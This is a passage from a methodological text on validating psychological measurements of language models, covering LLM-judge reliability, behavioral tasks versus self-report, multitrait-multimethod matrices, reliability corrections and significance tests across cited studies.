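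Agreement among the judges cannot replace the human averages in this calculation. In Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, each judge's score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

- score of judge *j* = *T* + *C* + *E*ⱼ

Judge *j*'s score can be modeled as *T* + *C* + *E*ⱼ, where *T* is the quality the judges should measure, *C* is the error they all share, and *E*ⱼ is the judge's own error. If all these components are uncorrelated, including different judges' own errors, the covariance between any two judges is Var(*T*) + Var(*C*). If it is .60, the true variance could be .60 with no shared error variance, .40 with .20 of shared error variance, or zero with .60. Every pair of judges has the same covariance, so adding judges does not help distinguish these cases. High agreement within a panel, which studies often report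 as reliability, is equally compatible with all three.

Separating the two parts requires an outside reference, which Sunkavalli calls an anchor. If the anchor reflects *T* and has no connection with *C*, its covariance with the judges is Var(*T*), and the rest of the judges' covariance is shared error. But an anchor can itself contain some of the judges' error, for instance if its authors consulted a language model. With two anchors, a researcher can in principle allow for this. Let *K* be the covariance between judges, *M*₁ and *M*₂ the covariances of the two anchors with the judges' average, and *P* the covariance between the anchors:

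- Var(*T*) = (*K* · *P* − *M*₁ · *M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂)

Suppose the true variance is .40 and the shared error is .20. The first anchor does not covary with the shared error, while the second has a covariance of .10 with it. Then *K* = .60, *M*₁ = .40, *M*₂ = .50 and *P* = .40, and the formula returns the true variance, (.24 − .20) / (1.00 − .90) = .40. Using the second anchor alone would give a true variance of .50 and a shared error of .10, half its actual size. The formula is undefined when an anchor contains all of the shared error, because the denominator is then zero.

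If Contreras's suspicion is right, self-reports partly reflect the common idea of a good assistant, and a study that validated its judges against them would count that idea as part of the trait.

The formula is not yet safe to use on real ratings. It assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality and to the shared error, and both real panels that Sunkavalli examined failed a preliminary check of this assumption. One panel consisted of three people rating 431 stories, and the other of six LLM judges from six providers rating 499 answers. Sunkavalli still applied the formula to the LLM panel, using artificial anchors whose correlations with the shared error were set at 0, .4 and .7. The estimates were .89, .96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation.

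Trait studies face two further obstacles. If judges and anchors all use rating scales with only a few steps, their correlations are not enough to determine the answer. A prompt shared by all judges can also give them a common error that the method cannot detect, so Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on such panels at all. Contreras's judges, like most, rated under one protocol.

If a panel includes at least two judges from one family, the researcher can still make a simpler comparison by checking whether they covary more with each other than with judges from other families. Under Sunkavalli's model, the excess covariance estimates the family's shared error. *CARE* (2026), a method for combining judges' scores, instead tries to model influences such as length and style directly. It may give better averages, but Sunkavalli notes that it treats any human reference as trustworthy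 and does not estimate the reference's error.

### When a judge can stand in for people

LLM judges are cheap enough to rate every response, so the practical question is how closely they must agree with people before they can replace them. Let *h* be the correlation between human and judge ratings, and *j* the correlation between self-report and judge ratings. The correlation between self-report and human ratings must then lie within this range:

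- *hj* ± √((1 − *h*²)(1 − *j*²))

For a correlation of .53 between self-report and judges, the range is:

| Correlation between humans and judges | Possible correlation between self-report and humans |
|---|---|
| .59 | −.37 to 1.00 |
| .80 | −.08 to .93 |
| .90 | .11 to .85 |
| .95 | .24 to .77 |

The extremes are unlikely in practice, but the judges' ratings alone cannot rule them out. Even a correlation of .59 between humans and judges barely constrains how either relates to a third measure.

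Contreras decided in advance to require human evidence for any trait on which the judges' average correlation with one another fell below .65. The table shows the results for the five traits. The third column gives the correlation between humans and judges divided by the square root of the human ratings' reliability, to correct for noise in those ratings.

| Trait | Judges with one another, per response | Humans with judges, per model, corrected | Self-report with humans | Self-report with judges |
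|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .83 | .80 | −.14 | −.11 |
| Verbosity | .66 | .95 | .40 | .20 |
| Responsiveness | .53 | .86 | .18 | .53 |
| Boldness | .48 | .78 | .10 | −.11 |
| Deference | .32 | .45 | −.10 | .14 |

The case for using LLM judges is strongest for guardedness, where they agree with one another and with human raters, and lead to the same conclusion about self-report. It is weakest for deference, where the judges do not agree even with one another about which models are deferential. Agreement with human raters is not sufficient, however. For responsiveness, the corrected correlation is high, but a researcher who used only judges would have concluded that the self-report scale works. The threshold of .65 is also a weak safeguard, because verbosity passes it even though the judges' ratings mostly follow word counts. With 25 models, all these values are rough.

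Before relying on an LLM judge, a researcher should have people rate a random sample of the same responses without seeing the judge's scores. The human and judge ratings should agree at the level the study will analyze. On the 300 responses that both humans and judges rated in Contreras's study, the correlation between their ratings ranged by trait from .14 to .60 across single responses and from .38 to .78 across model averages. A study of runs needs agreement across single responses, while a study of models needs agreement across model averages. A persona study like Zhang and colleagues', in which an LLM judge scored free text, needs agreement across personas.

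The researcher should then correlate the other method with the human ratings and with the judge's ratings of the same responses. The judge can stand in for human raters if the two correlations are close and the sample is large enough to rule out an important difference. This check matters most when the other method is a model's self-report, because an idea of the ideal assistant shared by the model and the judge would inflate their agreement. A successful check applies only to the trait, judge model and rating prompt tested, and it should be repeated if the provider updates the judge.

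## Using behavioral tasks and text measures as methods

Ratings always include some of the rater's own errors. Researchers can avoid these errors by scoring a model's actions directly, for example by counting the cards it turns over in a game or the words it writes. Such scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but their exactness doesn't guarantee that they reflect the intended trait. Researchers also use the word "behavior" for a range of procedures, some of which are much more like questionnaires than others.

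### Three kinds of behavior

| Procedure | Example | What the model produces | What it can share with a questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in a described scenario | Contreras's scenario items | the number of one option | self-description, fixed options, trait wording |
| Task with a computed score | a card game | a number, a yes or no, or a list of word pairs | often a one-number reply |
| Free text with counted features | a reference letter | ordinary prose | little beyond the model's general style |

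Scenario choices are closest to self-report. In Contreras's scenario items, for example, the answer is a prediction about the model's own conduct. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) object to validating a moral questionnaire with moral vignettes, because vignettes also have fixed answers and don't resemble the way people use these models. A study that compares a questionnaire with scenarios has two formats of self-report and still needs a measure of behavior.

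In a behavioral task, the model makes the decision itself, but it may reply in nearly the same format as on a questionnaire. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) ends its questionnaire and card-game prompts with nearly the same instruction, to reply with only a single number (1 to 5 for the questionnaire, 0 to 32 for the game). A model that favors high numbers will agree with more statements and turn over more cards.

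Free text shares the least with a questionnaire, provided the researcher scores it by counting something in it. Jung and colleagues used a text measure when they scored reference letters with word lists. They also had models give advice on moral dilemmas, but they used GPT-4o to classify which values the advice supported, which makes that score an LLM judge's rating.

### Matching traits to tasks

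Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. The models also did the four tasks that Kocielnik and colleagues later reused. The honesty task gives two scores, one for overconfidence and one for how much the model's confidence changes when it reviews its answer.

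Han and colleagues reviewed studies of people to decide which trait belongs with which task, and recorded the expected direction of each relation. In the table, a plus sign means that people high on the trait should score higher on the task. An expectation is in bold if the coefficient for all 12 models together has the same sign.

| Task score | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Self-regulation |
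|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | + | − | + | **−** | unclear | − |
| Stereotyping | **−** | **−** | **+** | − | **+** | − |
| Inconsistent confidence | **−** | − | **−** | **−** | + | **−** |
| Overconfidence | − | − | **+** | **−** | **+** | **−** |
| Sycophancy | **−** | unclear | **+** | **+** | + | + |

The signs match in 16 of the 28 cases with a clear expectation. (One other coefficient, for self-regulation and stereotyping, rounds to zero.)

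Each of these pairs measures two different traits. Extraverted people may take more risks because they seek excitement, but the number of cards turned over measures risk-taking rather than extraversion. A convergent correlation in Campbell and Fiske's sense would compare the card task with a questionnaire about risk-taking. Han and colleagues test whether models reproduce relations between different traits found in people. A model could describe its sociability accurately and still lack whatever connects sociability to risk-taking in people.

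The card game also shows how a task can measure something else entirely. Suppose 3 of the 32 cards are bad, a good card earns 10 points, and a bad card costs 70 and ends the game. After *k* good cards, turning another is worthwhile as long as:

- (29 − *k*) · 10 > 3 · 70

This holds until *k* reaches 8, so a player following the prompt's instruction to get the most points should choose 8 cards. A choice of 15 may reflect risk-taking or an arithmetic error, which is more likely because the model must answer with only a number. Stating the best number of cards in the prompt would remove the need for arithmetic, so any remaining departure from that number would be better evidence of risk-taking.

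Task scores, like questionnaire items, need a key that specifies what a high score means. Han and colleagues describe a high score for confidence on review as more consistency in one appendix table and as more inconsistency in another. The plots and regressions may simply use different codings. But if the regressions used the consistency coding, the matches in that row would fall from four of six to two of six.

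### How often the associations followed the human direction

For their main result, Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately. They ran each measure 27 times per model, three times for each combination of three standing instructions and three temperatures. They then regressed the task scores on the questionnaire scores, with a single run as the unit of analysis. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of these were in the direction expected in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

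The share of associations in the expected direction ranged by trait from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Most of the smaller models were near 50%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%. If the directions of a model's 28 associations were independent coin tosses, its share would fall between about 31% and 69% in 95% of cases, so only Qwen3 235B is clearly above chance. Han and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own confidence intervals.

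These figures are weak evidence about whether self-report distinguishes one model from another. The questionnaire items and the tasks had separate prompts, so the only differences they could share within a model came from the temperature and the standing instruction (empty, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions"). The regressions also included random intercepts for temperature and instruction, which remove much of this variation. Such a design should produce a result near 50% whether or not models that report more self-control also show more of it in their behavior.

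Han and colleagues also report coefficients for groups of models, which can hide opposite patterns. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the six small models (a coefficient of −10.46) and with more among the six large ones (6.61). Both coefficients are significant, but the estimate for all 12 models together is 0.91. Han and colleagues describe no term for the individual model in their regressions, so the group coefficients may mix differences between models with differences between runs.

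### What a persona changed

Han and colleagues then tried to change the traits with personas. One set of prompts described an agreeable character with words such as "supportive" and "compassionate", and another described a disciplined, goal-oriented one. They tested the agreeable character on sycophancy and the disciplined one on risk-taking. The unit is again a run, but this analysis compares the persona and default averages across all 12 models.

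*The Personality Illusion* measured the effect of a persona prompt by how well a score predicted whether the prompt was present. For self-reported agreeableness, the main coefficient was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by 1.03. Results were similar across three phrasings of the persona, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. The disciplined persona raised self-reported self-regulation (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant effect on the card game (−0.14 to 0.20). The summary published with the paper at ICML 2026 describes the effect on behavior as much weaker than the effect on self-report.

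The contrast is too large to dismiss, although the coefficients are not strictly comparable because the self-report regressions included six scores together and the behavioral ones included only one. Its meaning is less clear, because the persona prompts contain trait words that the questionnaire partly repeats. The disciplined character raised conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) more than self-regulation, as one might expect from prompts with words like "organized" and "focused".

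The behavioral tasks may also be a poor test of these characters. When a user disagrees about a moral dilemma, a compassionate character might well stand by the answer it considers compassionate. Zhang and colleagues found correlations of about .80 between self-report and scenario choices across personas, but their scenarios covered the same narrow traits as their questionnaire. The two studies are compatible if models play a character consistently when a situation clearly involves the trait, but hardly at all when only research on people links the situation to the trait.

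### Prejudice, morality and everyday requests

Jung and colleagues chose tasks closer to ordinary use. Their unit of analysis is the model. They gave 17 models three questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, one item per prompt, with five runs per model. Each questionnaire had a matching task.

| Questionnaire | Task | High score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | write reference letters for men and women | more gender-stereotyped wording |
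| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | recommend neighborhoods to white and Black users | wealthier areas for the white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | advise on a moral dilemma | advice that supports the moral value |

In the housing task, the paired requests differed only in the user's race, and the model chose from a fixed list of 20 neighborhoods per city. The comparison included 16 of the 17 models because Centaur did not follow the task instructions well enough.

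The rank correlations between questionnaire and task were negative or weakly positive for all three topics. Jung and colleagues describe the correlations for sexism and racism as weakly to strongly negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to look more prejudiced in the task. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score on the questionnaire but wrote letters that praised women for warmth and generosity.

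Correlations between the questionnaires looked much better. Sexism correlated with racism at .47, benevolent sexism with respect for authority at .43, and hostile sexism with fairness at −.37, all in the direction found in people. Jung and colleagues call this convergent validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's terms these are heterotrait-monomethod correlations, because they relate different traits measured by the same method, a questionnaire. Training models to reject offensive statements would lower sexism and racism scores together. With 17 models, the 95% interval for the .47 correlation runs from about −.01 to .78.

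Jung and colleagues suggest that direct statements about women or Black people trigger safety training, whereas a request for a reference letter does not. This seems plausible, and general capability could strengthen the effect. Larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show a larger gap in the housing task. A larger model may recognize racist statements more reliably and have learned more about the racial makeup of neighborhoods. If it predicts that users want neighbors of their own race, it will recommend different areas to users of different races, even without the beliefs that the questionnaire covers. The unequal recommendations would still matter to users but would be a poor measure of symbolic racism.

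The questionnaires were not fully reliable either. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items and Llama 3.1 8B to 28% of the racism items, which is close to what random answering would produce.

### Counting features of text

Contreras's text measures don't need a rater. He computed six features of the 2,500 responses, averaged them for each of the 25 models, and correlated the averages with the other scores for the relevant trait.

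| Text measure | Trait | Self-report | Human ratings | Judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per response | verbosity | .12 | .44 | .87 |
| Disclaimers | verbosity | .26 | .41 | .48 |
| Offers to continue | verbosity | .35 | .18 | .17 |
| Formatting per 100 words | responsiveness | .09 | .11 | .00 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 words | responsiveness | −.41 | .06 | .05 |
| Refusal phrases | guardedness | .39 | −.42 | .05 |

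The judges' verbosity ratings mostly follow length, so a study that treated these ratings and word counts as separate methods would report a convergent correlation of .87 that reveals little about the trait.

The correlation between self-reported verbosity and word count may be low partly because the two measure different things. The verbosity items are largely about disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, and a model can write at length without any of these. Self-reported verbosity correlates somewhat more highly with disclaimers (.26) and offers (.35), but with 25 models these differences could easily be due to chance.

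Contreras checked each measure against human ratings before interpreting it. The list of refusal phrases failed this check, because models that used more of the phrases were rated as holding back less. The list includes "I can't" but also advice to consult a doctor and any mention of emergency services, so a full answer to a medical question could count as a refusal. Contreras suspects that the list mostly caught polite deflections, since his prompts invited caution rather than outright refusal. Without the check, the list would have had the highest correlation with self-report (.39) of all six measures.

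By the same standard, only word count and disclaimers clearly pass, because the confidence intervals around the human correlations for the other three include zero. The marginal result for offers (.35, with an interval from .01 to .64) therefore uses a measure that human ratings don't support. However, the ratings are an imperfect standard for offers, because people rated whether the response gave more information than requested, and an offer to continue is not information. Contreras counted disclaimers per response, not per 100 words. Longer responses have more room for disclaimers, so the disclaimer correlation of .41 may partly reflect response length.

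A better check for a word list is to have people label a random sample of responses for the specific feature, such as refusal, and then count the cases the list misses and the responses it wrongly flags.

### Why a correlation with behavior may be low

A low correlation between a questionnaire and a behavioral task may mean that the questionnaire is invalid, but it can also come from an unreliable task, a narrow range of scores or a poor match between trait and task, and each explanation requires its own test.

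Reliability is the easiest to check, but the researcher should compare different versions of a task, not just repeated runs of one. Suppose 30% of the variance in a task score is common to all versions of the task, 50% is specific to one version (such as the payoffs in a card game), and 20% is random variation between runs. With ten runs of one version, the averages of two sets of five runs correlate at .80 / .84 = .95. But the average of ten runs of one version correlates with the average of ten runs of another at only .30 / .82 = .37. Running ten versions once each gives a reliability of .30 / (.30 + .05 + .02) = .81. Versions of the housing task could use different cities, and versions of the reference letter task could use different applicants.

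An unreliable measure of behavior can produce a misleading correlation with self-reports. In Contreras's data, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated responsiveness changed from .18 to −.42, with an interval that excluded zero, when he used only the four prompts written for each trait. The human ratings on those four prompts had a reliability of −.01, so they did not measure a stable difference between models, and the negative correlation doesn't show that models with higher self-reported responsiveness are less responsive.

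A narrow range in either score can lower the correlation between them. Contreras's models all rated themselves low on deference, between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale. The standard deviation was .32, compared with .66 for responsiveness. By the conversion formula for personas, a correlation of .40 in a panel with the spread of the responsiveness scores would fall to .14 in one with the spread of the deference scores, if behavior were equally uniform and the errors stayed the same. Researchers should therefore report the spread of both scores and compare it with the measurement error. Adding models that differ more on the trait is a direct test, because the correlation should rise if the narrow range was the problem. Within a single model, scores may not vary at all, and Han and colleagues mark cases where a model's self-reports varied too little to analyze.

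To test the match, the researcher needs at least two tasks for the same trait. If the tasks correlate with each other but not with the questionnaire, the questionnaire is probably the problem. If reliable tasks with enough range don't correlate with each other, they probably don't measure one trait, and no questionnaire could predict them all. Asking about the specific behavior, as Kocielnik and colleagues did, also helps. Contreras's results for guardedness suggest that the situation matters too. Self-report correlated with human ratings at −.14 over all 20 prompts, but at .35 on the four prompts that invited caution. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it justifies writing more such prompts but doesn't show that the scale works.

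### What to expect from people

Questionnaires do not predict people's behavior very well either. In people, broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviors, so a study that tests such traits against single tasks is likely to find a low correlation even if the questionnaire works as well for language models as it does for people.

Han and colleagues treat 100% as perfect agreement with people, but models could score below that even if they followed the human pattern exactly, because a weak correlation often has the wrong sign in a small sample. The table shows how often the sign would be right for such models, calculated with Fisher's formula and assuming independent cases.

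| True correlation | 16 cases | 27 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 64% | 69% | 84% |
| .20 | 77% | 84% | 98% |
| .40 | 94% | 98% | over 99% |

With 27 runs and a true correlation of .10, a perfectly humanlike model would match about 69% of the expected signs. GPT-4o's 68% could therefore reflect either chance or weak but humanlike relations.

The results of Jung and colleagues are harder to explain by low human correlations, because some of their correlations are strongly negative. In a sample of 16 models, a correlation below about −.33 differs significantly from a human value of .20, and a strong negative correlation would easily fall below that threshold. This test treats the models as independent, which makes significance too easy to reach, but low human correlations alone would not produce a reversal in sign.

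Neither study measured the correlation between questionnaire scores and its own tasks in people. Han and colleagues took only the expected directions of the relationships from the literature, and Jung and colleagues recruited 150 people to answer the questionnaires but not to write letters or recommend neighborhoods. Giving people the same questionnaire and the same text version of the task would provide this correlation. It would also test whether the task suits the trait, since a task that doesn't reflect a trait in people is a poor choice for testing it in models. Even then, with a panel of 25 models, an observed correlation of zero would have an interval from −.40 to .40, too wide to distinguish a questionnaire that fails from one that works about as well as it does in people.

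## Computing the matrix and testing its criteria

With a sample of 25 models, or even 75 personas, sampling error alone can determine whether a measure meets Campbell and Fiske's criteria, so the analysis has to show how uncertain each comparison is. The researcher scores every unit, estimates the reliability of the scores, computes the correlations, and resamples the units to obtain intervals. The researcher then tests each convergent correlation against the correlations between different traits that involve one of the same two scores. Every step has to use the same unit of analysis.

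### From scores to a matrix

In a study across models, the scores form a table with one row per model and one column per combination of trait and method. Five traits and three methods give 15 columns and 105 correlations: 15 convergent, 30 heterotrait-monomethod and 60 heterotrait-heteromethod. A persona study has one row per persona, with a separate table for each answering model. If some units lack scores, the researcher should compute all the correlations from the units with complete data. Otherwise, two correlations may differ only because they come from different units.

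The researcher should also keep the data behind each score, since estimating reliability requires it. Desai and colleagues, for example, assembled a table for each benchmark showing whether each model answered each question correctly. Rank correlations are a useful check in small panels, where one extreme model can account for much of an ordinary correlation.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error adds to the variance of a score but not, on average, to its covariance with another score, provided the errors in the two scores are independent. It therefore pulls the correlation toward zero. Spearman's correction for attenuation, published in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without this error:

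- corrected correlation = *r*(*X*, *Y*) / √(reliability of *X* · reliability of *Y*)

The difficulty is choosing the reliabilities, because each kind counts different things as error.

| Reliability across | What the researcher compares | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| runs | averages from two sets of runs | random choice of words |
| items | averages from two sets of items | peculiarities of single items |
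| prompts | averages from two sets of prompts or task versions | peculiarities of single situations |
| raters | averages from two sets of raters | differences between raters |

The correction for unreliability should treat variation across items, prompts or raters as error if the claim is meant to generalize over them. A claim that a questionnaire predicts how cautious a model seems to people in ordinary use generalizes over all three. The researcher therefore needs reliability across items for the questionnaire, and across both prompts and raters for the behavior. Using only reliability across runs would treat effects specific to the 20 prompts tested as part of the trait.

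Reliability must also be calculated for the same unit as the correlation. In Contreras's study, human raters agreed about individual responses almost equally on verbosity (.42) and guardedness (.43), but the reliability of the model averages was .31 for verbosity and .62 for guardedness. Since his correlations are calculated across models, the correction should use only the reliabilities of the model averages.

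### How far to trust a corrected correlation

Self-reported verbosity correlated at .40 with human ratings. For the self-reports, Contreras used the stability across runs, which was .994. The correction is therefore:

- .40 / √(.994 × .31) = .40 / .555 = .72

He reports .71, calculated from unrounded values. Almost all of the increase comes from the human ratings. Using the questionnaire's internal consistency (.940) instead of the stability across runs would give .74.

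The reliability of .31 may be too high for a claim about ordinary use. Contreras estimated it by splitting each model's ratings at random, so two ratings of the same response could fall into different halves, and an unusually long response could make the halves agree. Splitting by prompt would avoid this. If the reliability fell to .20, the corrected correlation would rise to .90.

The corrected value is very uncertain. The bootstrap interval for the original correlation ran from −.18 to .70, and dividing both ends by .555 gives −.32 to 1.26. Even this interval treats the reliability as known, although the reliability was estimated from the same 25 models. A reliability of .31 implies a correlation of about .18 between the two halves, with a 95% interval of about −.23 to .54 by Fisher's formula, so the reliability could be anywhere from zero to about .70. At .70 the corrected correlation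 would be .48, and at .10 it would be 1.27, which is impossible.

If the relation exists, .71 is a reasonable guess at how strong it would be with perfect measurement. The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for the relation, because an interval that includes zero still includes zero after correction. The corrected values for the other four traits are still low, between −.18 and .26.

The correction also assumes independent errors. If one judge scores both methods, or the model completes both in one conversation, part of the observed correlation may come from shared error. The correction would then enlarge that part too.

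### Resampling whole units

A bootstrap should cover the whole analysis, not just individual correlations. In a study across models, the researcher resamples the models, keeping all of each model's items, runs and ratings, and recomputes the matrix, the reliabilities and any corrected correlations for every sample. The middle 95% of the values for each result gives its interval. The researcher should also repeat any step that uses the data to choose items or set weights for every sample, because otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in that step.

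In a persona study, the researcher draws personas, and draws whole families when models fall into families. Drawing single ratings or runs would instead measure how much the results would change if the same models produced more data.

Contreras also analyzed the 906 individual human ratings in three ways that allow for several ratings per model. Self-reported verbosity significantly predicted the ratings when he only adjusted the standard errors for this grouping (*p* = .011), but not when he resampled whole models or when he fitted a regression with separate random effects for models, responses and raters (*p* = .10).

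In another analysis, he correlated self-reports with ratings separately for each of the 20 prompts. The average correlation was .22, and a test across prompts gave *p* = .008. Because the same 25 models answered every prompt, this is evidence that the relation would hold for new prompts with these models, but little evidence that it would hold for new models.

### Testing against the competitors

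The remaining criteria concern differences between correlations. Comparing two separate confidence intervals is not a valid test of such a difference, because a convergent correlation and its competitor share a score and come from the same units. Their sampling errors are therefore related. Steiger's test allows for this. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two correlations after Fisher's transformation, *a* their plain average, and *u* the correlation between the two scores that they do not share:

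- *z* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) · √(*N* − 3) / √(2 − 2*c*)
- *c* = [*u*(1 − 2*a*²) − ½*a*²(1 − 2*a*² − *u*²)] / (1 − *a*²)²

Here *c* is the estimated correlation between the two sampling errors. Contreras compares self-reported responsiveness with judges' and human ratings (correlations of .53 and .18, with *u* = .59), which gives *c* = .54 and *z* = 2.0, close to the 2.03 he reports. Treating the two correlations as independent would give *z* = 1.35 and *p* = .18 instead of his *p* of .04.

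A matrix can meet some of the criteria and fail others. In an invented example, two methods with unrelated biases measure several uncorrelated traits. Each score has a trait variance of 1, a method variance of 2 and an error variance of 1, for a total variance of 4.

| Entry | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1 + 2 | .75 |
| Convergent | 1 | .25 |
| Heterotrait-monomethod | 2 | .50 |
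| Heterotrait-heteromethod | 0 | .00 |

Suppose the study has 75 units and observes exactly these values. The convergent correlation differs significantly from zero (*p* = .03) and exceeds the heterotrait-heteromethod correlation (also *p* = .03). It is only half the heterotrait-monomethod correlation, but Steiger's test gives *p* = .09 for that difference, which would need about 98 units to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who counted a criterion as met unless the data significantly contradicted it would conclude that these measures meet all three criteria. The researcher should require evidence that the convergent correlation is larger than the heterotrait-monomethod correlation, and report the size of the gap with its interval.

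Correcting for attenuation, by dividing by the reliability of .75, raises the convergent correlation to .33 and the heterotrait-monomethod correlation to .67, so the convergent correlation is still the lower of the two. The correction removes only random error, and method variance counts as reliable variance.

Steiger's test compares two correlations at a time, but each convergent correlation has many comparison correlations. With six traits and two methods, there are ten heterotrait-monomethod and ten heterotrait-heteromethod ones. Exceeding all of them gets harder as the number of traits grows, because the largest of many noisy correlations tends to be high by chance. With 75 units, the largest of ten independent correlations whose true value is zero would average about .18. Bootstrapping the difference between the convergent correlation and the average of its comparison correlations avoids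 this problem, and the researcher can report the largest comparison correlation alongside that difference.

### What a pass rate hides

Zhang and colleagues summarized their results for the 75 documented personas as pass rates. They applied three criteria to six facets and three pairs of methods, in each of 20 combinations of answering model and prompt type, which makes 360 tests.

| Criterion | Tests passed |
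|---|---|
| Convergent correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Above the heterotrait-heteromethod correlations | 79% |
| Above the heterotrait-monomethod correlations | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

The first criterion was easy to meet. With 75 personas, any correlation above about .23 is significant at the 5% level, and the convergent correlations averaged .73. Zhang and colleagues describe only this criterion as a significance test. For the other two, they compare the sizes of the correlations, so a convergent correlation that is .01 larger than those it is compared with seems to count the same as one that is .40 larger.

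The overall rate of 68% also averages over large differences between facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed all three criteria in all of their 120 tests, so the other four facets together passed only about 52% of theirs. Creative imagination exceeded its heterotrait-heteromethod competitors in 33% of tests and its heterotrait-monomethod competitors in 18%. A developer could reasonably rely on the respectfulness scores but not on the creativity scores. The pattern was similar for personas built from chat logs, where the overall rates were 75% for WildChat and 63% for LMSYS.

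The 360 tests are not independent, because the same 75 personas appear in all 20 combinations and each score enters several tests. The margin of error around 68% would be about 5 percentage points if the tests were independent, but about 20 points if they carried only as much information as 20 independent tests. Resampling the personas and repeating all 360 tests each time would show how much the rate depends on this set of personas, though not how it would change with other answering models.

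A high pass rate also cannot rule out a stereotype that all the methods share. Suppose a persona's true trait accounts for 20% of the variance in every score, the answering model's stereotype of that trait for 40%, and method variance and random error for 20% each. If each trait and its stereotype are uncorrelated with the other traits and their stereotypes, the convergent correlations are .60, the heterotrait-monomethod correlations .20, and the heterotrait-heteromethod correlations zero. With enough personas, every test passes, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the stereotype.

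### The trap in removing each unit's mean

Subtracting a unit's own average from its scores removes any bias that a method adds equally to all of them, but it can also introduce negative correlations between traits. In the invented case with five uncorrelated traits, this centering raises the convergent correlation from .25 to .50 but lowers the heterotrait-monomethod correlation from .50 to −.25.

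The negative value is a result of the arithmetic. After centering, a unit's *k* scores add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero as well. If each centered score has variance *v* and the average covariance between two of them is *g*, then:

- *k* · *v* + *k*(*k* − 1) · *g* = 0
- average correlation = *g* / *v* = −1 / (*k* − 1)

With five traits of equal variance, the average heterotrait-monomethod correlation after centering is −.25, whatever the original correlations were. Suppose the five traits in the invented case really correlate at .80, making them barely distinguishable. Before centering, the convergent correlation is .25 and the heterotrait-monomethod correlation is .70, so the measures clearly fail. After centering, the correlations are .17 and −.25, and the measures pass. Campbell and Fiske's strictest comparison is now too easy to pass, because the convergent correlation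 only has to exceed a number that centering guarantees will be negative.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDIAL*, report such a change. They used each of five LLM-judge protocols to decide whether the text of a depression interview was enough to assess each of nine symptoms, and correlated the decisions across 560 real or simulated interviewees. Subtracting each interviewee's mean lowered the average correlation for the same symptom under different protocols from .738 to .620, and the average for different symptoms under the same protocol from .309 to −.069.

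If Xu and colleagues centered the scores by subtracting one mean over all 45, and the scores varied about equally, an average convergent correlation of .620 would make the correlations between different symptoms average about −.09. The observed average of −.069 is therefore close to what centering alone would produce. Xu and colleagues warn that centering changes the structure of the correlations.

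Centering can also discard real differences. A thorough interview probably gives evidence on most symptoms, and every judge should detect this, but centering removes that common component along with any judge's general leniency. The researcher should report the uncentered matrix first and compare any centered correlation with −1/(*k* − 1) instead of zero.

### One trait across units, or one unit across traits

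A convergent correlation in a multitrait-multimethod matrix compares two methods' scores on one trait across units. A profile correlation is computed across traits within a single unit. It shows whether a persona that scores higher on caution than on creativity by one method also does so by the other. It subtracts the unit's mean score under each method, so it ignores the unit's overall level.

Profile correlations can be high even when two methods barely agree on individual traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales using two methods. One extracted features with word lists and the other with GPT-4o. In both, GPT-4o then answered the scale items as if it had written the post. Across posts, the two methods' scores for the same scale correlated at .06 on average, about as weakly as scores for different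 scales. Within a post, however, the two 26-scale profiles correlated at .71 on average.

Harry and colleagues conclude that the methods capture the same traits but are calibrated differently. Calibration can't be the explanation if it means a different average or spread, because neither affects a correlation across posts. A more likely explanation is that the scales have different typical scores, as in the persona profiles earlier. Some scales run from 1 to 5, others from 1 to 7 or from −1 to 7, and people may endorse kindness more than power in almost any post.

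Suppose the methods agree perfectly on the typical level of each scale, and let *s* be the share of the variance within profiles that comes from those levels. The profile correlation is then roughly:

- *s* + (1 − *s*) × .06

This equals .71 when *s* is .69. Standardizing each scale across posts before comparing profiles removes the effect. The correlation pooled over all posts and scales then equals the average of the 26 separate correlations, .06. Comparing each profile with those of other units, as Zhang and colleagues did, also guards against the effect.

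Neither kind of correlation shows whether two methods give the same score, so Zhang and colleagues also computed Lin's concordance coefficient. It is lower than the ordinary correlation when two sets of scores differ in average or spread. For respectfulness in the WildChat personas, self-report and judged free text correlated at .79, but the concordance was .43. The self-reports ranked the personas well, but a developer could not use them to predict the judge's rating of a given persona.

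## Fitting confirmatory factor models with trait and method factors

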